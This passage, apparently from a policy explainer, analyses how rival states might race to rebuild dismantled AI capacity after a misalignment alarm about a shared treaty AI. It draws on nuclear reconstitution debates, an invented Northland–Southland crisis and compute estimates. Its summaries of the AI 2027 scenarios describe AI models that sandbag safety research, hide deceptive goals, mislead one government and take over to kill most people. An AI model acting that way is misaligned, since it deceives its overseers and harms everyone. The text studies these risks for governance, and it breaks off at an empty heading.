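# Races to rebuild dismantled national AI capacity

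## What a reconstitution race would be

A reconstitution race is a crisis in which two rivals hurry to rebuild a weapon or technology that both have dismantled, each because it fears that the other will rebuild first. Nuclear scholars have long worried about such races, because a state that scraps its warheads keeps its physicists and blueprints. Thomas Schelling's warning about a disarmed world is the best-known statement of this worry.

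Artificial intelligence (AI) could produce the same kind of crisis. Suppose two rival states each run an advanced AI programme and come to think the competition too dangerous to continue. They design one system together, called a shared AI, move their laboratories, power grids and perhaps their armed forces over to it, and dismantle the national systems it replaces. Some years later, engineers find signs that the shared AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such evidence, true or false, is called a misalignment alarm. Both states now want to depend less on the shared AI, but neither has a substitute ready. Either could start rebuilding one, and each knows that the other could.

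No such settlement exists. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of even an ordinary arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China, and he called both the commercial and the superpower race "barely controlled" (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). The two governments have since announced a dialogue on AI, but that is far less than building a system together. Any account of a reconstitution race in AI is therefore conjecture, based on nuclear analogies, models, and a few measurable facts about chips and software.

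### Where the idea of a shared AI comes from

Rivals often stay armed even when both would be better off disarmed. *Freeing Thucydides*, a short and openly speculative 2026 essay, traces this to the security dilemma, in which a state that disarms alone becomes vulnerable to its neighbours and has little assurance that they will keep a promise not to take advantage. Courts and police make promises credible within a country, but rival great powers have no court above them that both would trust with enough force to bind them.

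An AI system might fill that gap. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) speculates that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the means to enforce it, including military means. This would require giving a very capable AI exactly the goals its designers choose, which nobody can yet do.

The best-known version is fictional and comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that a team of forecasters published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China have both built devastating arsenals with the help of their AIs. In 2029 they agree to replace the two national systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to help both countries flourish. The outgoing AIs design it and the hardware it runs on, and the United States replaces its old chips with the new ones under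 international monitoring. The deal is a sham because both national AIs were already misaligned, and their successor inherits their goals and kills almost everyone in 2030.

Alongside their story, the forecasters seriously argue that co-designing a superintelligence (an AI much better than people at every mental task) to carry out a treaty is impossible today but would be easy once someone had solved how to align such systems. Replacing the old systems would still be tricky. If one side defected when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the treaty AI and all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide a data centre, but by then the treaty AI would run most of the infrastructure around it and would be bound to track it down.

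All of this assumes that the treaty AI works. If the two states come to suspect it, they lose confidence in its searches for hidden data centres at the same time as in everything else it runs. This doesn't happen in *AI 2027*, because nobody discovers the truth about Consensus-1 in time.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 follow-up written with the same team, adds detail about how the settlement works. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the special chips that can run nothing else take nearly a year to make. In the meantime, the signatories shut down about 90% of the computing capacity relevant to AI and hope that the undeclared remainder stays below 5%. The numbers are invented, but a real settlement of this kind would face the same difficulty, because it would begin with many idle chips in known places and some in unknown ones.

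Proposals closer to present policy stop well short of a shared AI. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that one laboratory, the best in the world, build a single base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that gave up AI systems with military uses would also lose the cures and wealth those systems would produce. This objection has less force against a shared AI, which would still supply the civilian benefits, but it applies again as soon as an alarm makes those benefits doubtful. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a slowdown that each side can verify, leaves each country's own AI companies in place.

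### What an alarm might look like

An alarm can be ambiguous. *AI 2027* describes such a case earlier in its story. An older AI model, Agent-3, finds that random noise improves the performance of its successor, Agent-4, on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity, loosely like brain scans, keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Any one of these findings could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to give false positives. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model, partly because the Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

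In the follow-up scenario, the American government orders formal tests of the same model, gets ambiguous results, and shuts it down because it judges the model more likely than not to be misaligned. Chinese experts read the published results and lean toward thinking the model was aligned. They suspect that Washington condemned it for refusing to serve American dominance, and their own compromised AI encourages that suspicion. The Chinese company then freezes its stolen copy but keeps the file accessible in case it changes its mind. The scenario illustrates how two rivals could reasonably read the same test results in opposite ways, though it is not evidence of how often alarms would be ambiguous.

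### What a state could rebuild from

A state that had dismantled its advanced AI might still hold weights, compute or know-how. Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to deal with each separately, so *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats securing weights, securing algorithmic secrets and controlling compute as different problems.

Weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the file can skip training, which is the slow and expensive part, and needs only enough chips to run the model. Goldstein and Salib point out that a model, like any software, can be copied endlessly at no cost. They see this as a benefit because it makes sharing free, but it also makes a dismantling agreement hard to verify, since an inspector who watches a government delete the file can't tell whether another copy exists.

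Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. It is much harder to hide than a file. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. They also report the view that a covert project (AI development hidden from the other parties) running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That view assumes open projects exist. If both states have dismantled theirs and have just stopped trusting the shared AI, a hidden project could be slow and still be ahead. If an agreement leaves declared chips idle or restricted, they form a compute overhang, capacity that could speed development if the agreement failed.

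Know-how consists of the training methods, code, and experience of what goes wrong that people remember or have written down. It is the hardest ingredient to give up, because a state cannot erase what its engineers remember. It can also make the other ingredients matter less, since a state with better methods would need fewer chips, which would be easier to hide. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked how a deal could hold if both governments knew an extremely efficient recipe for superintelligence, since each could then run such systems in secret.

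Model weights are useless without chips to run them. A state that has chips but no weights can train a new model if its engineers know how, but this takes longer than loading an old one.

### Breakout, warning, latency and two kinds of stability

Breakout time is how long a state takes to gain a forbidden capability after deciding to break or leave an agreement. Warning time is the part of that period left for a rival to respond after it detects the rebuilding. If a state needs twenty weeks to rebuild and its rival notices after eight, the rival has twelve weeks of warning. If the rival notices only after twenty, it has no warning, despite the long breakout time.

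Latency is the ability to build a weapon or system without having built it. A latent state has broken no promise and may never intend to, but its neighbours know that its breakout time, the time it would need to build the weapon or system, is short.

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on incentives, and two kinds of stability are easy to confuse. Arms-race stability is the degree to which neither side gains, in ordinary times, by building up. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains, in a crisis, by acting first. A theatre can have the first without the second. If its floor is flat, one person standing up to see better makes everyone behind stand too, and nobody sees better than before. Steeply raked seats make the theatre arms-race stable because nobody gains by standing. But if it has only one narrow door and somebody smells smoke, anyone who waits to find out whether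 there is a fire risks being at the back of the crush. The theatre is therefore crisis unstable, though a visitor on a normal evening would not notice.

A shared AI might do for two rivals what the raked seats do for the audience. A misalignment alarm is the smell of smoke.

### Ten days after an alarm: a hypothetical

In this invented example, two states, Northland and Southland, deleted their own advanced models five years ago. They also sealed most of their AI chips in warehouses open to each other's inspectors, and handed their hospitals, power grids and much of the inspection work to a shared AI. Northland secretly kept one copy of its last model's weights. Southland kept no weights, but it has more sealed chips and pays its former AI scientists to teach.

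On day 1 an auditor in Northland adds noise to a copy of the shared AI and finds that the noise makes it better at safety research, as in *AI 2027*. Northland reports this to the joint commission the same evening, as the treaty requires. On day 2 Southland's engineers repeat the test and find a weaker effect, and a few wonder whether Northland is looking for a way out of the treaty. Nobody proposes switching the system off, because the hospitals depend on it.

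On day 3 Northland's cabinet takes military logistics off the shared AI and calls forty former model-builders to one site to advise on the test results. This is prudent whether or not the alarm is true. On day 4 Southland's intelligence service notices that the forty people have stopped turning up to work. It would normally ask the shared AI what they were doing, but now it asks its human analysts, who offer two explanations and cannot tell which is right.

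On day 5 Southland responds modestly. It gives the commission an hour's notice, then opens a tenth of its sealed chips to check that they still work. On day 6 Northland asks whether Southland has kept any old weights, and Southland truthfully answers no. Northland's ministers do not believe it, because they have kept old weights in their own vault.

On day 7 Northland copies its hidden weights onto a working machine and confirms that the file still loads. Its ministers tell one another that they have not decided to do anything with it. On day 8 Southland, worried that a warehouse with a known address is an easy target, scatters its chips and suspends inspections for seventy-two hours to keep the new addresses secret. Without inspectors there, Northland assumes that Southland is rebuilding, and on day 9 it starts adapting the old model, officially to obtain an independent check on the shared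 AI. Southland sees the jump in electricity use, and on day 10 it begins training its own model around the clock, putting off safety tests until the run is finished.

By then both states are racing, the commission has not met for four days, and nobody has established whether the shared AI was misaligned. Each government can defend every step it took as a precaution, but to the other government those steps look much like the start of an attempt to win.

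The story shows how a race could happen, but not how likely one is. The race could have stopped on day 5 if the treaty had required both sides to open sealed chips together, or on day 6 if Northland had admitted to its copy and invited Southland to inspect it. Southland might also have waited if it had known that it would see Northland's rebuilding within a week and that the work would take a year.

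### The questions a designer must answer

To judge how tempting it would be to rebuild first, someone designing or assessing such a settlement needs to know how long rebuilding would take and whether the other side would notice. The time needed is still an open question. Barnett and Scher's unanswered research questions include how long a given actor would take to build an AI data centre or reach a particular level of capability.

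1. How fast could each side rebuild, given the weights, compute and know-how it is likely to have kept?
2. How visible would the rebuilding be, and how much warning time would that leave?
3. How tempting would it be to move first after an alarm, for a government that does not want a race?
4. What should each side destroy, what should it keep, and what should it leave where the other can see it or reach it?
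5. What rules should govern the days after an alarm, when both governments have to act before they know whether it is true?

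## Whether the ability to rebuild steadies a crisis

An older question underlies those five. If two rivals have disarmed and each knows the other could rebuild, does this make a crisis calmer or more dangerous? Nuclear strategists have argued about this since 1946 and have produced two theories. According to the first, the ability to rebuild deters violations, because a state that breaks the agreement gains little if its rival soon catches up. According to the second, it provokes a race, because a state that expects its rival to rebuild will want to finish first. Someone designing a shared AI settlement has to plan by one or the other, either letting both sides keep the means to rebuild, as the first theory suggests, or making rebuilding slow and difficult, as the second does.

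*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) tests the first theory against the objections of the second. Christopher Ford had been the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, and in 2007 he suggested on the Bush administration's behalf that a world without nuclear weapons might need the ability to rebuild them. In 2010 he still thought the idea worth considering, but he found most of the objections hard to answer.

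### The theory that rebuilding deters

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by an American committee in 1946, proposed that an international authority own every dangerous nuclear plant. Each plant would still be on some country's territory, and the authority could never post more than a token guard against that country's army. As Ford recounts, the committee therefore proposed spreading the plants among the leading nations. A government that seized the plants on its territory would then gain little, because the others could seize theirs and keep up. The committee also thought it dangerous to start with all the plants in the United States, because other governments could then rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

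This scheme is probably the nearest nuclear precedent for a shared AI. One institution would have run a dangerous technology for everyone's benefit, in facilities that national governments could seize. In 1946 the committee planned only for theft by a country, because it did not have to consider whether reactors might have goals of their own. The United States proposed a version of the scheme to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted.

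In 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave the idea a more military form. He wrote about the "mobilisation base", the factories, plans and trained people that let a country expand its forces quickly. He argued that a country with a good mobilisation base could sign arms treaties more safely because it could respond before a violation did much harm. The prospect of a fast and expensive race would also discourage violations. Kahn had in mind a country that still had plenty of weapons, and he was much more pessimistic about one that had none.

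In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer and disarmament campaigner Jonathan Schell applied the idea to a world without nuclear weapons. Earlier plans for abolition had seemed to need a world government to enforce them, and he saw no willingness to create one. He proposed to rely instead on the fact that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons. If one power suddenly built an arsenal, the nations it threatened would build their own and restore something like the Cold War balance, so a government that foresaw this would have no reason to start. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint", and his treaty would therefore let the main powers keep considerable preparations for rearmament, at an agreed level of readiness.

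Later versions differ mainly in how much each state keeps and how quickly it could rearm. In 1993 analysts at RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, described major powers that could rebuild several hundred to two thousand weapons within months. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on what he called virtual nuclear arsenals, wanted states to keep the parts of their weapons (missiles, guidance sets, warheads, fissile material) but store them separately. They could then threaten to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

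American policy already relies on a mild version of the theory. Since the 1990s the United States has cut its deployed warheads while holding others in reserve, and in 2010 the Obama administration argued that modern weapons factories would let it cut the reserve too. Ford also points to Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but could build them. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the US secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, and Ford thinks Japan's unused ability was part of the reason. So governments do respond to weapons nobody has built yet. But the United States had thousands of warheads throughout, and neither case tests Schell's claim about a world without them.

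### The theory that rebuilding provokes

In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling starts from the same premise as Schell, that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons cannot be erased, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Schelling, whose work had shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, first made the argument in a 1962 article on deterrence under total disarmament. In 2009 he complained that the new campaigners for abolition had still not worked through what would happen in a major war.

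He began by asking what it means to "have" the bomb. India had exploded a nuclear device a couple of years before he first discussed the question in 1976, and it claimed to want only peaceful explosives. His analogy was the Swiss army, which Switzerland doesn't really have but could have tomorrow if it decided today. He therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a schedule showing how many weapons, of what explosive power, a government could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India, having already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

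A schedule shows something that a single total does not. In this invented example, two former nuclear powers decide to rearm on the same day.

| Weeks after the decision | First state's weapons | Second state's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 40 | 5 |
| 26 | 100 | 100 |

The two states would count as equal under a treaty that compared them at six months. But the first state has a monopoly from week 4 until some time after week 8, and for longer if the second is slow to notice and starts late. Schell's argument relies on the last row of the table, while Schelling was worried about the rows above it.

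He then argues that inspectors can't remove the problem. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or at the bottom of a well where the water would hide it from radiation detectors. Only the fear of a whistle-blower might deter a government from hiding some. Even a responsible government would therefore make sure that it had material available for a crisis, and it would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

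The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and the war that began that year produced them. If a major war broke out in a disarmed world, or looked likely, each government would expect the others to start building nuclear weapons and would start too. Schelling described several things that the first to succeed might do, all of them, he noted drily, in self-defence. It could bomb its enemy's nuclear laboratories and stockpiles, keep building, and demand surrender. It could threaten to bomb unless the enemy stopped work and admitted inspectors to search for whatever remained. Or it could attack the enemy's leadership.

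Governments would prepare for this in peacetime, with hair-trigger plans to rebuild, lists of rival facilities to hit first, and regular drills. He concluded that "it would be a nervous world" in which every crisis was a nuclear crisis.

He did suggest two possible solutions. Former nuclear powers could make it known that they would promptly answer any rearmament with their own, which is Schell's kind of deterrence. Or, once a crisis had begun, the rivals could quickly reach a "rearmament agreement" and build small deterrent forces together, under the inspections they already had for disarmament. He thought this "might, just might" work.

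Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace since 1945, expected trouble as soon as a treaty abolishing them took effect. *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* quotes a line from the 1962 article, that nothing "short of universal brain surgery" could erase the memory of how to build the weapons. Waltz argued that any sensible government would cheat because others might, and that once a state believed its existence was at stake there would be a "mad scramble to rearm".

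In an earlier essay on virtual arsenals, which Ford quotes, Waltz also attacked Schell's slogan. He argued that factories can't deter factories, because only the weapons they produce can do that. The interval before the weapons exist gives an aggressor an opening, which Waltz illustrated with a Cold War scenario called the Hamburg grab, in which a state seizes a city before its victim can mobilise and then holds it. By the time the victim has rearmed, its only remedy is to threaten nuclear war over one city, which few would believe. One can accept this point without sharing Waltz's favourable view of nuclear weapons. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they had a similar worry about short attacks timed to end before the victim could finish rebuilding.

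Kahn belongs to both camps. He thought a completely disarmed world would be "hopelessly unstable" unless somebody found a way to deal with hidden weapons. If a disarmament agreement broke down, he warned, the side with a lead might convince itself that a preventive war would be a public service, because it would stop the arms race before a balance of terror returned. His two positions are consistent because he judged a violation by its size relative to what everyone else still had. Ten hidden warheads barely affect a rival with a thousand, but they could be decisive against a rival with none. On this view, the ability to rebuild is useful to a country that keeps an arsenal but can't adequately replace one.

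### Replies to the second theory

Alex Bollfrass, who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, answered Schelling's essay within weeks of its appearance that autumn. In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009), he denied that a handful of nuclear weapons would settle a war. Borrowing from the writer Ward Wilson, he argued that destroying cities does not win wars. Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. This is a fair reply to the idea that a few bombs would force a surrender, but it is weaker against the first of Schelling's three possibilities, in which the leader uses its bombs on the rival's nuclear sites to stop it from catching up.

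Bollfrass also expected a disarmed world to have a strong system for punishing violators with conventional forces, and better relations between the United States and Russia, since otherwise they would never have disarmed. The RAND analysts, however, thought that a conventional response might work against a state like North Korea but found it very hard to imagine one against China or Russia. And good relations at signing would not guarantee good relations twenty years later, when the ability to rebuild would matter.

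His last argument, that leaders would weigh the consequences before rearming, finds some support in Ford. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts, doubted that an American president would restart weapons production without an extraordinary threat if doing so would set off rearmament around the world. David Kay, a weapons inspector, recalled that Allied inspectors between the world wars had ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles because acknowledging them would have forced hard choices. Such reluctance would slow a race, but it would also weaken deterrence, since a potential cheat could hope that its rivals would ignore its violations.

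Some defenders of virtual arsenals have tried to show that the race to rebuild would be safe. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to launch their weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford replies that the winner would have a strong incentive to do so, whatever its official plans, unless the loser's facilities were invulnerable. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, suggested that the first forces to return to readiness would steady the rest of the process. Ford finds this an astonishing concession and asks why states should give up ready weapons if those weapons are what steadies a crisis.

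The more promising approach is to ask when each theory holds. In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, looks for the conditions under which states would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might. He also points out that virtual deterrence rests on self-help, the principle that states must look after their own security, which opponents of disarmament usually invoke. Ford takes a similar position. He calls a disarmed world that relies on rebuilding notably unstable, but he wants to compare it with the likely alternatives, since the ability to build nuclear weapons is spreading whether or not anyone plans for it.

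The two theories also apply at different times. Deterrence explains why a government would leave the agreement alone in an ordinary year, while Schelling's argument explains what the same government does once it expects others to rebuild. A settlement could be safe for decades and still become dangerous within a week if that expectation took hold. Anyone planning for a misalignment alarm should therefore assume that Schelling's argument applies, unless there is good reason to think the conditions for deterrence would hold during the crisis. Four such conditions recur in the nuclear debate, but applying them to AI is a matter of inference because nobody has yet rebuilt a dismantled AI programme.

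### Do both sides rebuild at the same speed?

The ability to match a rival's rebuilding deters only if neither side can get far ahead. Mazarr thought that unequal speeds were perhaps the most serious problem with his own proposal. He feared that dictatorships might rebuild faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups can obstruct the work. Acton and two colleagues noted in 2010 that Russia could probably make far more plutonium cores than the United States, because Russia remakes its warheads continually, whereas the United States built its stock once and then maintained it. Lost skills would also slow some states more than others.

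Ford expects governments to compete over speed even in peacetime, by designing warheads for quick assembly or making parts in advance. A treaty could in theory impose equal speeds, but he finds this very hard to picture in practice, because the parties would have to harmonise secret weapon designs and military procedures while each was tempted to cheat.

AI looks unlikely to meet this condition. A state that had hidden its old weights would start well ahead of a rival that had to train a new model. The parties could equalise declared compute by counting chips, but they couldn't equalise know-how, because an outsider can't see that one laboratory has a better training method than another. Equality also might not last, since researchers working on civilian software might accidentally find a method that let their country rebuild faster. And both governments would have to believe that the speeds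 were equal, which would be hard when neither could prove that it had deleted its weights.

### Could the means of rebuilding survive an attack?

Schell insisted that a nation's capacity to rearm must survive a first strike, since otherwise the leader in a race could destroy it. Two supporters of virtual deterrence, Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, thought that deep tunnels would mostly solve this. Ford answers that the whole chain has to survive, from the warhead stores to the communications. To stop a missile on a patrolling submarine, an enemy has to destroy the missile or the submarine, and both are hard. But if the missile is in storage, with its warhead elsewhere and the submarine at a pier, the enemy can attack the assembly site, the port, the loading equipment or the route between them. Breaking any one link may be enough, and conventional weapons might do it.

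Inspection makes this worse because a thorough system reveals each side's critical sites to the other. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability trade off "fairly directly".

In AI, weights and know-how would be hard to destroy, but chips are more vulnerable. If nearly all AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres, as in the estimate that Rodriguez and Cox reported, a state's ability to rebuild depends on a modest number of big buildings that need a lot of electricity. An enemy could attack them with missiles or sabotage, without a rebuilt AI. Scattering the chips, as Southland did in the hypothetical, would protect them only by defeating the inspections. A shared AI adds a vulnerability that has no nuclear equivalent. If it runs the power grids, the system that both governments have stopped trusting controls the electricity they need to replace it.

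### Can each side see what the other is doing?

Cold War strategists never quite settled whether an enemy should be able to see urgent preparations in a crisis. Schelling recalled one idea that an enemy should not notice them, in case it took fright, and another, partly contradictory, that they should be so conspicuous that an enemy could tell when nobody was making them. He thought most strategists preferred to need as little mobilisation as possible. Ford adds that a state would have to practise rebuilding to stay good at it, and that a drill during a tense period could be mistaken for real rebuilding and start the race it was meant to deter. But Blair expected crews without recent experience to make more mistakes, and a race would tempt them to cut corners on safety.

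Rivals could detect only some attempts to rebuild AI capacity, and the fastest method is also the hardest to see. Training a large new model takes many chips and a lot of power for a long time, so a rival has a fair chance of noticing. Loading old weights onto machines that already run something else is faster and could take place inside one building. An alarm would make matters worse if the shared AI had been doing much of the inspecting, since neither side would trust its reports.

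### How much do the first few weapons decide?

Bollfrass and Schelling disagree mainly about whether the first few weapons are decisive. If they are not, governments can tolerate losing the race and so can wait.

Missile defences could lower the stakes. Schell wanted a disarmed world to have large, well-tested defences, so that a cheat's small and untested force would probably fail. Keith Payne, another contributor to Mazarr's book, thought defences could also protect the facilities a victim needed in order to rebuild. But the cheat may have defences too, and could use them to block the few weapons its victim managed to rebuild. Some analysts have therefore considered banning missile defences altogether in a disarmed world. The German scholar Harald Müller proposed instead to keep any one country's defences well below the combined missile forces the others could muster. Ford thinks defences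 would help somewhat, though they might push states into preparing to rebuild larger arsenals.

The advantage of rebuilding AI first depends largely on what the first rebuilt system can do. A model that has spent five years in a vault would probably be weaker than the shared AI and might give its owner little more than a second opinion, whereas even a crude first bomb can destroy a city. Two other features of AI could make rebuilding first more valuable. A state with one working model can run as many copies as its chips allow, but it has to build every bomb separately. And if AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, an early lead could widen. The second state in the invented schedule catches up by week 26, but a state that started rebuilding its AI late might never do so. It is unknown how strong this effect would be for a country restarting from an old model, and this may be the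 most important uncertainty in the comparison.

However, two states that dismantled their advanced AI could keep their nuclear weapons, which nuclear abolition rules out by definition. The state that fell behind in rebuilding could still threaten nuclear retaliation, so it would be harder to coerce than Schelling's victim, who has nothing to retaliate with. Kahn made a similar point about keeping enough weapons to absorb a violation. This protection would be weaker if the shared AI ran the nuclear forces or their warning systems, or if a rebuilt AI could find and disable those forces.

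### Other countries and other motives

Both theories are easiest to state for two countries, but more than two would be involved. By 1997 perhaps forty countries had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons. Ford discusses a worry about "wildfire" proliferation, in which each state that prepares to rearm gives its neighbours a reason to do the same. He thinks the cost of protecting a whole production chain might limit serious preparations to a few rich states, which would ease the worry somewhat. A shared AI run by two great powers would face a similar problem from the start if other countries kept their own AI programmes. Each partner might reasonably hold some capability back as insurance against a third country, and the other partner could not be sure that it was not the target.

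Ford also raises an objection that he says has received little attention. The threat to match a violator deters only a state that wants an advantage in that weapon. A weak state that fears a strong neighbour's tanks might prefer a world where everyone has nuclear weapons to one where nobody does, so the prospect of others rearming would not deter it.

The point applies with more force to AI after an alarm. A government that rebuilds because it thinks the shared AI may be dangerous isn't seeking an advantage over its rival, so the rival's promise to rebuild too won't deter it. But it also has less reason to mind if the rival does rebuild, provided that neither gets far ahead. Schelling's crash rearmament agreement, a faint hope for two enemies on the edge of nuclear war, may suit two governments better when both are trying to get away from the same AI.

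## Estimating how fast each side could rebuild

Schelling asked how many weapons a government could have by what date. For AI, that question needs three separate estimates, because a state can recover in three ways that take very different lengths of time. It can load an old model it secretly kept, train a replacement for one it deleted, or build a better model than either state had when they gave theirs up.

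Rebuilding time can mean three things, all counted from the day a government decides to rebuild. It can be the time until an old model is working again, the time until a state without weights has trained a model about as good as the one it lost, or the time until the state has a model better than the best of the old national ones. Confusing them could be dangerous. Advisers who tell a minister that the rival is two years away may mean the third, while the rival could have its old model running within days.

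An analyst can set the clocks for a particular state in four steps.

1. Estimate how much weights, compute and know-how the state probably kept, giving a range for each.
2. List the jobs the state would have to do for each clock, and mark the ones that can overlap. Engineers can prepare training data while builders wire up a data centre, but they can't train a model until the chips have power.
3. Add up the longest chain of jobs twice, once with the fastest plausible figures and once with the slowest.
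4. Use the fast end of the range to predict how a frightened rival will behave, since it will assume the worst. Use the slow end to judge how long one's own side would have to live with a shared AI it no longer trusts.

### Running an old model

A model's size is its number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights) multiplied by the size of each one. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, a state also has to load the weights into the fast memory attached to AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights need 13 chips (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each would hold both.

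Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality, which cuts the number of chips needed to 7. A model ten times larger, at one byte per parameter, would need 125 chips, which would still fit in one room.

Thirteen chips hold only one copy, though. That might be enough for a second opinion on the shared AI, but it wouldn't run a country's hospitals and power grids. A state with 100,000 chips could load about 7,700 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. There are therefore two times to estimate for running the AI, one for the first copy and one for enough copies to matter.

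Loading a terabyte model file takes minutes or hours. The team also has to find the software that ran the model, adapt it if the chips have changed, and check that the file is intact. Restoring the model might take a few days for a team that had rehearsed, or weeks for one that had only saved the file. The team's government might also want to test the old model before relying on it. If engineers had used that model to help build the shared AI, both systems could have the same fault.

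Inspectors also can't confirm that a state has deleted its last copy of a model's weights. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium by comparing what a reactor should have produced with what the state declares. Copying a file uses nothing up, so hidden weights leave no such shortfall. A state could also keep a smaller model that it had trained to imitate the original, and the treaty would have to say whether that counted as a copy.

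The parties could try to guard the file of model weights for as long as it exists. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who helped with the proposal, describes data centres with outgoing connections so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards who search people for portable drives. For a one-terabyte file to take twenty years, the connection could carry no more than about 13 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem. Plan A uses these measures to contain AI systems. They would also constrain a government if its rival's inspectors had been in the building since training began, but they would not cover models it trained before the inspectors arrived.

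Even a state that honestly deleted everything would not start from zero. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of strong models, and no treaty can recall the copies, so any country could use them to rebuild. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how such agreements might end, assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of China's. If Chinese companies published their best models right up to the signing, the best public models would be roughly that far behind the American frontier. The parties could widen this gap by ending publication some years before they dismantled their own systems. Public models favour neither rival, but they are also available to every third country.

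### Retraining a lost model

A state without the weights it wants has to train a new model. The time this takes is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run divided by the number its chips can do each day. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. In a large run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so they might reach 35% of that speed. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips would therefore take

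5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 14.3 million seconds,

or about 165 days. Five times as many chips would finish in a fifth of the time.

| Size of training run | On 100,000 chips | On 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 165 days | 33 days |
| 5 × 10^27 operations | 4.5 years | 331 days |

The smaller run is about as large as the largest runs of 2025, according to outside analysts' estimates. The second row shows a run ten times larger because developers seldom publish the size of their runs, and the best models of late 2026 may have needed runs several times larger.

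The calculation covers one training run that works the first time. It leaves out earlier small experiments, collecting and cleaning data, restarting after chips fail, later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems, and any safety tests. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an analysis by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, measures lead time, the time from planning a model to deploying it. Lead times have grown because developers once needed to rent only small amounts of compute, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips and wait for delivery, and now also have to build large data centres.

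But the arithmetic can also overstate the time. If engineers find a method that needs half as many operations, the run takes half as long, so reproducing an old model takes less and less computation as long as research continues. A state that has carried on with related civilian work could need less than 165 days, though one that has to recover its data, code and team would take longer.

The chips also need a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates construction times from satellite images, permits and company statements. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that, by Epoch's data, large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The fastest gigawatt site was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which was aiming for 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Finke, also using Epoch's data, puts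 the fastest construction of any frontier data centre at around four months.

The four-month figure may be the most relevant, because repeating an old training run doesn't take a gigawatt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together drew over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents need about a third of a gigawatt, or somewhat more. A state also doesn't have to wait for the whole site to be finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would be working in March 2026, eighteen months before the last.

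The same analysis puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A state that had kept its chips would already have paid for about two-thirds of a new data centre. It would still need the building, the cooling and the grid connection, which take time as well as money.

All of these are commercial projects with normal access to suppliers, and some of the times are targets that the builders had not yet met. A government in a crisis could ignore planning rules and take electricity from factories, but it might also be waiting for transformers it had ordered from the rival.

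### How many chips a state could hide

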